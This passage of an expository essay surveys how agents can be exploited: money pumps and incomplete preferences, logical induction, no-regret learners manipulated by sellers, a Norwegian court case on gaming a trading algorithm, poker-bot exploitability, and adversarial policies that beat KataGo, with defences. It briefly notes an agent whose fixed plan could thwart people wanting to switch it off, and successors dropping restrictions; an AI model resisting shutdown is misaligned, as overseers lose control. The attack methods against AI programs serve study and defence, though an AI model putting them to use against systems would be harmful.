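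Petersen gives two answers. If the agent knows which choices lie ahead, or has probabilities for them, it picks a whole plan at the start, and following one acceptable plan doesn't make the others unacceptable. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay and a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off for the water.

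Petersen proves limits on how much the rule can fill in the agent's missing rankings when the agent may face choices it never considered. The rule fills in nothing if the new choices contain no new options. If they do, the amount it fills in stays below a limit set by the number of options the agent can't rank against one another, and some sets of options remain unranked however many choices the agent makes.

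A commenter in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that Petersen's agent just completes all its preferences at the first step. Even if it does, a trader still can't make a sure profit from it. The objection is more serious for anyone who wants to switch the agent off, because the agent has already chosen its plan by then, and it doesn't help them much that it might have chosen a different one.

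### Paying any price to avoid a tiny risk

A simpler counterexample is an agent that violates continuity. It buys cakes for someone with a nut allergy and follows a lexicographic rule, considering taste and price only when the risk of a reaction is equal. Its preferences have no cycles, but no improvement in taste or price can make up for any extra risk, so they violate continuity and the agent doesn't maximise expected utility. Yet each swap it accepts moves it up a fixed ranking, so no series of swaps can leave it with the same cake and less money.

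Gustafsson accepts that this is not a true money pump, only something close to one. Suppose the user would pay $10 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of a reaction. At the same rate, removing a one-in-a-billion risk is worth a cent. The agent would pay $1 to remove it, and would still pay $1 if the risk were a thousand times smaller. A seller can therefore collect $1 for removing almost no risk. Gustafsson considers this nearly as irrational as a sure loss, and calls it fanatical to be willing to pay any finite amount for a tiny improvement.

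Bales replies that the loss is not guaranteed, because the payment buys a slightly safer cake, and that a capable system might have such preferences. He also doubts that they are easy to exploit. An agent that cares overwhelmingly about safety will consider whether a dollar would buy more safety elsewhere and whether the seller is lying. This defence is reasonable for an agent that compares all its uses of money, but a shopping agent that compares only the cakes on one page will pay for the safer one.

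### Do capable agents avoid sure losses?

The other premise is a prediction that capable systems will not be open to sure losses. Bales doubts it partly because successful organisations are exploitable in principle. A three-person company board that decides by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, just as an agent that counts attributes can. Many boards still vote this way despite strong competition between companies, presumably because nobody exploits them or because voting has other benefits.

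Removing every inconsistency also has drawbacks. The effort could go into something more useful, such as understanding prices better. Exact expected-utility calculations become intractable when an agent describes the world in enough detail. And a system with cyclic preferences might not want to build a successor whose preferences are consistent. Suppose the system prefers C to A and its successor prefers A to C. The successor would pay to swap C for A, even though the original system considers A worse.

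Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation pushes systems towards expected-utility maximisation, mostly in common situations and where somebody is trying to exploit them. This conclusion is much weaker than the original premise. It also fits developers' usual practice of fixing the failures that turn up.

Real money pumps seem to be rare among people. Contributors to an online discussion, *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, struggled to find a clear case. They considered habitual gamblers, who may just be paying for excitement, and an acquaintance who kept buying games consoles and reselling them cheaply when he couldn't pay his rent. He may have been bad at budgeting. Several suggested that victims notice after a few rounds and change their behaviour.

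Software may be easier to exploit. Bales mentions that an adversary could get hold of a system's source code. The adversary could then try thousands of offers on a private copy, and any offer that exploited a flaw there would also work on every other copy until the developer fixed it.

Competition among traders can reduce the losses. If one trader charges the agent $1 for each swap around the A, B, C cycle, a rival who also knows its preferences can charge 90 cents, and the first can drop to 80. If a swap costs a trader five cents to carry out, the fee can fall to about five cents, so a full round costs the agent 15 cents instead of $3. This protection disappears if only one trader has worked out the preferences, or if one company controls every offer the agent sees. Competition also doesn't stop the agent from going round the cycle more often.

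More recent exchanges focus more on what developers will build than on theorems. Critics of the expected-utility argument point out that a utility function over actions, like Shah's, can include limits on what an agent does. For example, a trading program could make the trade a profit maximiser would make if that trade is legal, and otherwise do nothing. A chess program that considers only legal moves is very strong without trying to break into its opponent's computer.

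The opposing view is that systems that care only about results will be easier to train and will outcompete the others. Profits arrive daily, for example, whereas a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. AI systems that design their successors might also drop the restrictions. The critics admit that these worries are real, but they concern training and competition, and money-pump arguments do little to settle them.

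### Losses that maximisers suffer too

False information can mislead even a perfect expected-utility maximiser. In the lamp example, suppose the unknown seller really delivers only half the time. Buying from them is then worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20 = $5 to the user, compared with $22 from the reliable shop. If a forged record puts their delivery rate at 90%, the agent buys from them anyway, which leaves the user $17 worse off on average.

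Threats can exploit an agent that maximises expected utility. Suppose a seller demands $20 and threatens to file a false complaint that would cost the user $50. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the seller will follow through, so refusing would cost $30 on average. The agent therefore pays the $20, unless it also counts the further threats that paying will attract. If it instead had a fixed and well-known rule of never paying, a seller who knew the rule would have nothing to gain by making the threat, though the user would still lose $50 if the seller filed the complaint anyway.

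## What guarantees against exploitation can a bounded learner have?

Arguments about sure losses usually depend on the assumption that an agent can work out what its own beliefs imply. A bounded agent can't do this for everything it believes, so it can't be perfectly coherent. Someone with more time or computing power may then find a bet that is certain to lose the agent money.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the 87,653rd digit of π as an example. If that digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because a mathematical truth follows from any statement. The laws of probability require an agent to be at least as confident of a claim as of anything that implies it, so a coherent agent must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

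An agent that hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly put the chance of a 7 at 10%. But if it sells a 10-cent ticket that pays $1 for a 7, anyone who has calculated that the digit is a 7 can buy the ticket and make a certain 90 cents. In 1950, I. J. Good noticed this conflict between probability theory and limited reasoning.

### Prices that no fast trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues replace coherence with a weaker requirement. They treat the agent's probabilities as prices. If the agent gives a claim a probability of 30% today, it must buy or sell shares in the claim today for 30 cents each, and each share pays $1 if the claim is true. A slow process, such as a community of mathematicians, publishes more proofs every day.

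Traders see all the prices so far and decide what to buy and sell. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some polynomial, such as n² or n³. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits the agent if the trader's net worth, across every day and every scenario that the published proofs leave open, has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. A logical inductor is an agent that no efficiently computable trader can exploit.

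For example, suppose an agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If somebody publishes a proof on day 10, the trader has risked only $5 by then. After 1,000 days it is $500 ahead, and its profit keeps growing.

A trader can profit without knowing which claims are true. Suppose it buys ten shares in one claim at 20 cents and ten in another at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If a proof then shows that at least one of the claims is true, the shares are worth at least $10, even if nobody ever finds out which.

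Because of the limit on risk, a trader that profits only by raising its stakes doesn't count as exploiting the agent. It might buy ten shares and sell them at a higher price, then do the same with 100 shares, then 1,000. It makes money each time, but the amount it could lose also grows without limit.

This demand has many consequences for what the agent believes. If the agent kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents as n grew, a trader could keep buying shares, and about one in ten would pay $1. So the price must approach 10 cents, unless some fast method predicts the digits better. If a fast program can list theorems, one a day, the agent's price for the day's theorem must approach $1 as the days pass, often long before anyone has proved that theorem.

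### How to find the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such an agent exists by describing an algorithm for it. The algorithm sets each day's prices so that traders can gain almost nothing.

Suppose that at price p, one trader wants to buy 0.7 − p shares in a claim and another wants to buy 2(0.4 − p), where a negative number means selling. Together they want 1.5 − 3p shares, which is zero at a price of 50 cents. At that price, one trader buys 0.2 shares and the other sells 0.2, so the agent takes on no risk. If the traders want to buy at every price, the agent charges $1, and nobody can profit by buying a share at that price.

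This works only if the traders' orders change continuously with the price. Consider the claim "the price of this claim today is below 50 cents". A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 cents or more would make money at any price the agent set. If the trader's orders must change gradually, it neither buys nor sells at some price near 50 cents. For similar claims with a threshold of 80 cents, a logical inductor's price approaches 80 cents.

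The full algorithm has three parts:

- The first part sets prices against a single trader. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist for any number of claims at once, and a brute-force search finds prices at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. Its total gain is therefore less than 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … cents, or $1.
- Another part scales down a trader's orders so that it can never lose more than a budget of b dollars.
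- The last part combines all efficiently computable traders into one firm, adding one more trader each day. Trader k with budget b has a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, so the firm's members can never lose more than $2 between them.

If any one trader could make unlimited profits, the firm would too, because its share of that trader's profits would eventually outweigh the $2. But the agent sets its prices so that the firm gains less than $1 in total. So no efficiently computable trader can exploit the agent.

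This takes an enormous amount of computation, since the agent has to simulate a growing list of traders and search for prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues call the runtime "abysmal" and don't intend the algorithm for practical use. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, adds that the limit on traders does not have to be polynomial time. A stricter limit makes the agent faster but protects it against fewer traders.

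The agent may also take a very long time to reach good prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate a deadline by which the price of each provable claim will be close to $1. With such a deadline, we could decide whether any claim is provable by checking its price at the deadline, and mathematicians have proved that no general method can do this. A trader could therefore make a large but limited profit before the prices improve.

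### From prices to choices

A logical inductor provides probabilities but doesn't choose actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to choices. The paper's agent faces a long series of decisions. In each round it picks one of several options and receives a reward between 0 and 1, but it never learns what rewards the other options would have given. It also states an estimate of its reward.

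The agent considers a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A test is a round in which the agent follows the hypothesis's recommendation and compares the reward with the promise. The agent is a bounded rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
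- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have good evidence against it. On the tests of that hypothesis, the running total of reward minus promise must fall without limit.

Suppose an agent can choose between a sure payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under standard decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit and choose it if it's 1. But nobody is likely to be able to do that, and a digit as unpredictable as a coin toss is worth only 0.5, so the sensible choice is the 0.6.

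Oesterheld and colleagues show how an agent learns to choose this way when it faces a series of such decisions, each with a new digit. Suppose the sure payoff alternates between 0.6 and 0.3. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payoff and promises exactly that amount. Taking the sure payoff always yields the promised amount, so the agent can't have evidence against this hypothesis. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least as high as the sure payoff in all but finitely many rounds.

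Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. It earns 0.5 on average when tested, as long as the agent's choice of when to test isn't correlated with the digits. The agent's estimate must therefore eventually be at least 0.49 in every round. Other hypotheses promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, which pushes the estimate up to 0.5.

So in the long run, the agent's estimates are at least 0.6 in half the rounds and at least 0.5 in the other half, which averages to at least 0.55. Because the agent is not allowed to overestimate, it must earn at least 0.55 on average. It would earn 0.45 by always taking the sure payoff and 0.50 by always taking the digit. If it can't predict the digits, it can reach 0.55 only by taking the 0.6 when that is on offer and the digit otherwise.

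### An offer that pays only if the agent declines it

Oesterheld and colleagues also consider the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The agent chooses between a sure 0.5 and an offer that pays 1 if the agent's program would reject it and 0 if the program would accept it. For example, a shop could attach a large refund only to orders it predicts the agent won't place.

An agent that knew everything about its own program would run into a contradiction. If it knew that it would take the sure 0.5, the offer would be worth 1, so it should accept the offer instead. But if it knew that it would accept the offer, the offer would be worth nothing, so it should take the 0.5.

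A bounded rational inductive agent avoids this because it considers only the rewards it actually receives. When it follows the hypothesis that recommends the sure 0.5 and promises 0.5, it always receives 0.5. When it tests a hypothesis that recommends the offer and promises 1, it always receives 0. The agent therefore takes the sure payoff in nearly every round.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward that it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate. The winning hypothesis pays its bid and receives the reward, so it loses money if it promises too much.

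Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance in each round, such as 1/(n × i²) in round n for the ith hypothesis on the list. Each hypothesis's cumulative allowance grows without limit, so even one with a bad record is eventually tested again. But the total allowance across all hypotheses in a single round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on, which stops the agent from overestimating in the long run.

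In the adversarial offer, suppose the hypothesis that recommends accepting is first on the list, and a rival hypothesis can always bid 0.5 for the sure payoff. The first hypothesis must save about 0.5 before it can outbid the rival, and it loses that money each time it wins because the offer pays nothing. Its allowance over a million rounds totals about 14.4, enough for 28 tests. The agent forgoes 14 in total on these tests, out of the 500,000 it would have earned by always taking the sure payoff.

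Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such an agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, though slightly more is enough. If a hypothesis could predict the agent's choice, it could always recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would then never test that hypothesis, and so would have no evidence against it.

### No Dutch books in the limit

Suppose that in every round one option gives a reward of at least L, which may change from round to round, and that a fast program can identify this option and calculate L. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward will eventually be at least as high as the average of L. So if the agent can always refuse a bet and keep what it has, no series of bets can leave it worse off on average in the long run.

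The guarantee sets no limit on when this happens, and the agent can lose money in any finite number of early rounds. The total loss can also keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For example, in the adversarial offer, the agent never completely stops testing the bad hypothesis. Bounded-optimal programs can perform well from the start, but their designer has to find the right program for the environment in advance.

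The agent also tries to maximise only the current round's reward. Suppose a shop offers it a choice between a $6 discount and a $5 discount. If it takes the $6, the only discount available the next day is $2, and the original choice returns the day after. Always choosing the $6 saves $4 a day on average, whereas taking the $5 every day would save $5. A bounded rational inductive agent learns to take the $6, which is consistent with the guarantee because it gets the best discount available each day.

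In games against other agents, a bounded learner is guaranteed the most it can secure with a single fixed action, whatever the other player does. Two such learners can also learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. But fixed actions secure very little in games that reward unpredictability. If an agent earns a point for calling heads or tails correctly and the opponent chooses which side is up, a fixed call secures nothing, while a random one earns half a point on average. Oesterheld and colleagues chose not to require rational agents to randomise.

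### Leading a learner into a bad choice

Many learning algorithms aim instead to keep regret low. Regret is how much less a learner earned than the best fixed alternative would have earned, and a no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks to zero. Common no-regret methods are mean-based: they keep a running total of what each action would have earned so far and almost always choose the action with the highest total. An opponent who knows this can plan ahead to exploit it.

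Suppose a marketplace has three stores and runs either a red or a blue promotion each day. The agent picks a store before it knows the colour, and afterwards sees what each store would have earned the user. The marketplace makes or loses money only when the agent picks Store C.

| Agent's choice | User's gain, red day | User's gain, blue day | Marketplace's gain, red day | Marketplace's gain, blue day |
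|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store A | $1 | −$10 | $0 | $0 |
| Store B | −$10 | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Store C | $0 | $0 | −$20 | $20 |

The marketplace couldn't make any money by announcing a fixed mix of red and blue days and sticking to it. Store C is the user's best choice only if at least half the days are red, because otherwise Store B is better. But with that many red days, the marketplace at best breaks even on Store C. The most a player can earn by committing to a strategy in this way is its Stackelberg value, which here is $0 a day.

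The marketplace can do much better against a mean-based learner by running 100 red days and then 100 blue ones. The learner picks Store A on the red days, after which A's total is $100, C's is $0 and B's is −$1,000. On the blue days, A loses $10 a day, so its total falls to $0 after ten days and the learner switches to C. Store B is now the best choice, but its total takes all 100 blue days to climb back to $0. The learner picks C for about 90 days, and the marketplace earns about $1,800, an average of $9 a day.

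The learner has no regret at the end. It gained $100 from Store A on red days, lost it on blue ones, and then earned nothing from Store C. Choosing A every day would have lost $900, and choosing B or C every day would have earned $0.

The mistake shows up in the learner's swap regret, which is how much more it could have earned by consistently replacing some actions with others, such as playing B every time it had chosen C. That swap would have gained the user $10 on each of the 90 days, so the learner's swap regret is $900.

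### Why low swap regret protects a learner

Deng, Schneider and Sivan prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) that if a learner's average swap regret shrinks to zero, an opponent's average payoff can't stay above its Stackelberg value.

This is because, if the learner's swap regret is low, Store C must have been close to the user's best choice for the mix of red and blue days on which the learner picked it. The marketplace could have announced that mix from the start and earned about as much, so its average earnings on those days can't be much above its Stackelberg value. The same is true of the days on which the learner picked A or B.

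Low regret is enough when there are only two actions, because replacing every A with B is the same as choosing B every day, and ordinary regret already includes that comparison. This is why the marketplace needed a third store to carry out its plan.

One way to achieve low swap regret is the Blum–Mansour algorithm, which keeps a separate set of scores for each action. The scores attached to Store C show which store would have been best at the times when the learner leaned towards C. In the marketplace game, B would soon have the best score in this set, because the red days on which B did badly count for little in it.

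*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse. If a learner can build up a swap regret of R, then in some game an opponent can earn R/2 more than its Stackelberg value would bring over the same number of rounds. In this game, the opponent has 2ᴺ actions if the learner has N, so a learner with ten actions faces an opponent with 1,024. A learner with high swap regret therefore isn't exploitable in every game, and many real opponents will have fewer actions they could use to exploit it.

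Low swap regret doesn't reduce what an opponent can gain by committing to a strategy in advance (its Stackelberg value). *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) cites a proof by Deng and colleagues that an opponent can always get at least this value from a single no-regret learner. If a monopolist does best by committing to a high price, the learner will end up paying it. The protection can also take a long time to become effective, because the opponent's earnings may fall towards the Stackelberg value very slowly (*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*, 2026).

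### Hidden values and groups of learners

Sellers often don't know how much a buyer wants an item, and this creates another way to exploit a buyer that learns. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman and colleagues, 2017) describes a seller who gives an item away at first and overcharges for it later.

Suppose the shopping agent can order one lamp a day for 1,200 days. The lamp is worth $10 to the user on half the days, $20 on a quarter and $40 on the remaining quarter. The agent knows each day's value, but the seller doesn't. The agent decides whether to order before it sees the price, like a bidder in an auction with undisclosed rules. It keeps a separate running total of gains and losses for each of the three values, and orders as long as ordering has paid off so far on days with the same value.

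At a fixed price of $10, the seller would sell 1,200 lamps and earn $12,000. The seller would earn the same amount by selling 600 lamps at $20 or 300 at $40. But the seller can earn more by making the lamps free for 600 days and then charging $40.

| Lamp's value | User's gain while lamps are free | User's loss on each later order | Later orders | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $3,000 | $30 | 100 | $4,000 |
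| $20 | $3,000 | $20 | 150 | $6,000 |
| $40 | $6,000 | $0 | 150 | $6,000 |

The seller earns $16,000, a third more than with any fixed price. The agent keeps paying $40 for $10 lamps until it has used up the gains from the free ones. Braverman and colleagues prove that a more elaborate scheme can get the seller nearly the full value of the items, which here would be $24,000. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this to auctions with several mean-based buyers. The seller needs to know only that the buyers are mean-based, not which algorithm they use.

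The agent in this example has no swap regret within any of its three accounts, because never ordering $10 or $20 lamps would also have earned it $0 on them. We can see its mistake only by comparing the accounts. If it had stopped ordering $20 lamps on the day it stopped ordering $10 ones, it would have kept $2,000 of its gains on the $20 lamps. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* cites 2025 work by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showing that learners need stronger conditions than low swap regret when information is hidden or the game has several stages.

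A simple rule against bidding more than an item is worth to the user would also help in this case, because the agent would not pay $40 for a $10 lamp. Cai and colleagues report that the seller's best auction against a single mean-based buyer with this rule can be found by solving a fairly simple optimisation problem, but they found obstacles to extending this to several buyers.

Several learners can be vulnerable together even if each has low swap regret. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) proves this for the Blum–Mansour algorithm with a small game. Two learners each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point for matching an opponent's choice, while the opponent earns a point when the learners disagree. Both learners see the same history, so they choose 1 with the same probability p, but they draw their choices independently. They therefore disagree with probability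 2p(1 − p). By alternating between 0 and 1, the opponent can keep p near one half, so the learners disagree about half the time. If the learners shared a single coin toss, they would match the opponent just as often on average and never disagree.

Low regret can be the wrong aim if payoffs depend on how likely the agent is to choose each option. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with two options, where p is the probability that the agent picks the first. The first option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second always pays p/4 more than the first. An agent that always picks the first option earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because the second would have paid 1. An agent that always picks the second has no regret but earns only 0.25, the least possible in this example.

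### Which exploiters, and by when

Each of these guarantees covers a particular class of exploiters over a particular period. Logical induction limits the total profit of traders with bounded risk and polynomial computing time, but the guarantee includes neither a figure for that limit nor a time by which the profit stops growing. Bounded rational inductive agents eventually earn, on average, at least what a fast program could have secured for them, with each round judged separately. Low swap regret protects a single learner from a planning opponent in a finite game whose payoffs both sides know, if the game goes on long enough.

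A developer relying on one of these results therefore has to check who the agent will deal with and how often. The results don't protect someone who buys a desk lamp every few years, because their agent will never play enough rounds with the same seller. A company that places thousands of similar orders a day might benefit from a learner with low swap regret, but a seller who can't see how much each order is worth to the company could still overcharge it.

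## What can an opponent gain by studying a fixed policy?

Many agents stop learning once they are in use. An opponent can no longer steer such an agent by shaping what it learns, but can study its policy for months, find the best reply to it and use that reply repeatedly.

The best-response gap measures how much this reply is worth. Consider a two-player game in which one side wins exactly what the other loses. Let π be the agent's policy, σ the opponent's policy, and u(σ, π) the opponent's average winnings. If v is what the opponent would win in equilibrium, then

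gap(π) = (the largest u(σ, π) over every possible σ) − v

In rock, paper, scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, v is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock, draws with paper and loses to scissors, so they win 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25 points a round on average. Always playing rock would break even and always playing scissors would lose 0.25, so paper is the best reply and the gap is 0.25.

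An opponent can't exploit a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses each move at random with equal probability. If the player's probabilities for rock, paper and scissors are r, p and s, then an opponent who always plays paper has an average net gain of r − s wins per round. Always playing scissors gains p − r, and always playing rock gains s − p. These three numbers add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all three are zero, which happens only when each probability is one third. The choices also have to be unpredictable. A program that plays rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation uses each move a third of the time, but an opponent who knows the order can win every round.

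A good record against ordinary opponents doesn't show that the gap is small, because the record averages over the opponents a player has met, while the gap depends on the worst possible opponent. Suppose most players in a league always choose scissors. The player who favours rock wins 0.25 points a round from each of them, while the player who randomises evenly only breaks even. The rock player may top the league and still lose 0.25 points a round to an opponent who studies them.

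### A trading program with a predictable price

The Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012) describes a fixed rule that two people learned to exploit. The brokerage Timber Hill ran a program that offered to buy and sell certain shares on the Oslo stock exchange all day. The program asked slightly more than it bid and was meant to earn the difference. It raised both prices whenever somebody bought from it and lowered them whenever somebody sold to it, regardless of the trade's size.

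Suppose the program bids 99 kroner, asks 101, and moves both prices by 1 krone after every trade. A trader can then do the following.

| Trader's order | Price | Program's next bid and asking price |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 1,000 shares | 101 | 100 and 102 |
| Buy 10 | 102 | 101 and 103 |
| Buy 10 | 103 | 102 and 104 |
| Buy 10 | 104 | 103 and 105 |
| Buy 10 | 105 | 104 and 106 |
| Sell 1,040 | 104 | 103 and 105 |

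The trader pays 105,140 kroner and gets back 108,160, a profit of 3,020. The four small purchases cost little but raise the program's bid for the whole holding. If the program had moved its prices by 1 krone per 1,000 shares, those purchases would have raised its bid by only 0.04 kroner, and the trader would have lost about 1,000 kroner.

Two day traders who didn't know each other both worked out the rule without access to the program's code. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. According to Information Age, Larsen told a newspaper, "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves".

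Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 cases and the other with 30, all between November 2007 and March 2008. The traders grossed 243,000 and 156,442 kroner, or between 5,000 and 6,000 kroner per case, though they sometimes lost money. The method worked only because few other people traded these shares. Even so, the traders usually had to finish within minutes, before someone else's order disturbed the pattern.

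Oslo's district court convicted both men of market manipulation in October 2010 and gave them suspended prison sentences. An appeal court acquitted them a year later, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two on 2 May 2012. Judges on both sides agreed that the trades fell within the wording of the ban. But the majority held, with some doubt, that the men should not be punished, because they had traded openly, had done little harm to the market, and had behaved in a way other market participants accepted.

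The leading opinion for the majority added that a firm may sensibly choose an exploitable program if a better one would cost more than the losses. The main dissent pointed out that a human trader would soon notice the losses and stop, whereas the program repeated its mistake for months.

### Poker programs that treat similar hands alike

Poker programs offer a more precise test, because researchers can check what a program would do with every possible hand. In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, each of two players holds two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. Players can bet any number of their remaining chips. The version played in the annual computer competition has over 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many for a program to compute a strategy for each one.

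The leading programs of the mid-2010s therefore used templates. They grouped hands of similar strength and potential, allowed only a few bet sizes, and calculated an approximate equilibrium for this smaller game. In a real game, the program looked up the most similar situation and played the stored strategy. It had to play all the hands in a group the same way, even if some were somewhat stronger than others.

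In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) measured how much an informed opponent could win from these programs. Their method, local best response, starts by treating every hand the program could hold as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, using the program's actual strategy. For example, if strong and weak hands are equally likely and the program bets with 80% of its strong hands and 20% of its weak ones, a bet raises the probability of a strong hand from 50% to 80%.

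The method then compares its possible actions, assuming that nobody will bet again. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the method estimates a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40 chips. If it bets 100, it estimates that the program will fold half the time, and that its own chance of winning will be 30% when the program calls. The bet is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 100) = 45 chips, so the method bets.

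Lisý and Bowling tested four programs with several sets of permitted bets. The table gives the largest average loss they measured for each program, in big blinds. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets at the start of a hand.

| Program | Loss per hand, in big blinds |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4.79 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4.02 |
| Act1 2016 | 3.30 |
| Folding every hand | 0.75 |

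A player who always folds loses one big blind in half the hands and half a big blind in the rest, an average of 0.75 a hand. So each program lost at least four times as much to this opponent as it would have by folding every hand. Yet Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in the 2016 competition, where matches among the top three were decided by less than 0.024 big blinds a hand. Act1 was less exploitable than Slumbot but had lost to it.

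Most of the losses came from the way the programs grouped hands. When the opponent could only fold, call, bet the size of the pot or bet everything, it still won between 2.6 and 4.0 big blinds a hand, even though the programs' own models almost always included these options.

A fifth program distinguished every hand but considered only those four actions. Against an opponent limited to the same actions, it could lose at most 0.09 big blinds a hand. When the opponent could use 56 bet sizes, the program lost 2.40, because it had to treat any bet outside its four actions as the nearest one among them.

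These figures are lower bounds, so a cleverer opponent could win more. When limited to the four actions, local best response lost 0.54 big blinds a hand to the fifth program, although a perfect opponent would have won 0.09. But local best response also needs the program's full strategy, which an ordinary player doesn't have. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) mentions that programs built with related methods later beat professional players, but those wins don't measure how much a perfect opponent could win either.

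The obvious remedy is a finer grouping. But Waugh and colleagues had already found that a program with a finer grouping can be easier to exploit. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the program's model includes only opponents who call, and leaves out opponents who reply with a huge raise. These are the program's average winnings in chips:

| | Opponent calls | Opponent raises |
|---|---|---|
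| Small bet | 0 | −1 |
| Medium bet | 1 | −10 |

If the model treats all bets as small ones, the program bets small and can lose at most 1 chip, the same as the equilibrium result of the full game. A finer model that includes the medium bet makes that bet look better, because nobody in the model ever raises. The program switches to it, and the best-response gap grows from 0 to 9 chips. The extra detail helps the program exploit the opponents in its model but makes it weaker against real ones.

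### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go has no hidden information, so a perfect player wouldn't need to randomise, but nobody can calculate perfect play. The strongest programs learn mostly by playing against themselves. This lets them correct any weakness they can find in their own play, which might seem to protect them from exploitation.

Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and combines it with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

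Their attacker learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo:

- It trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
- When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but could not see the network's internal weights.
- It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, which also searched more, as it began to win.

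The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. After KataGo was given a rule that stopped it from passing in such positions, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

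A second attacker, trained against the patched program with about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, found a different strategy. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until a move before the capture.

The second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. More search helped KataGo somewhat, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

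Two perfect players who take each colour equally often would each average half the points. A 97.3% win rate therefore means KataGo's best-response gap is at least 47 percentage points at that setting, and a better attacker could win more.

Amateurs beat the attacker, which beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so the results form a cycle as in rock, paper, scissors. Ranking players by their usual results can't reveal this kind of weakness. Years of use by enthusiasts and professionals apparently didn't reveal it either, because Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier exploitation of it.

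Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the attacker was still predicting its opponents' moves with KataGo's network. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, though a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have since beaten several top programs in the same way.

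Keeping a program secret gives only limited protection, because an opponent can develop an attack on a public program and then try it on a private one with similar training.

### Training against the attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with the dangerous rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program, and the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games when the program used 4,096 visits.

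In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly by training new attackers against each defended program instead of relying on old ones.

- The KataGo networks of December 2023 and May 2024 had practised on many more ring positions.
- Another program went through nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat it and it learned to beat the attacker.
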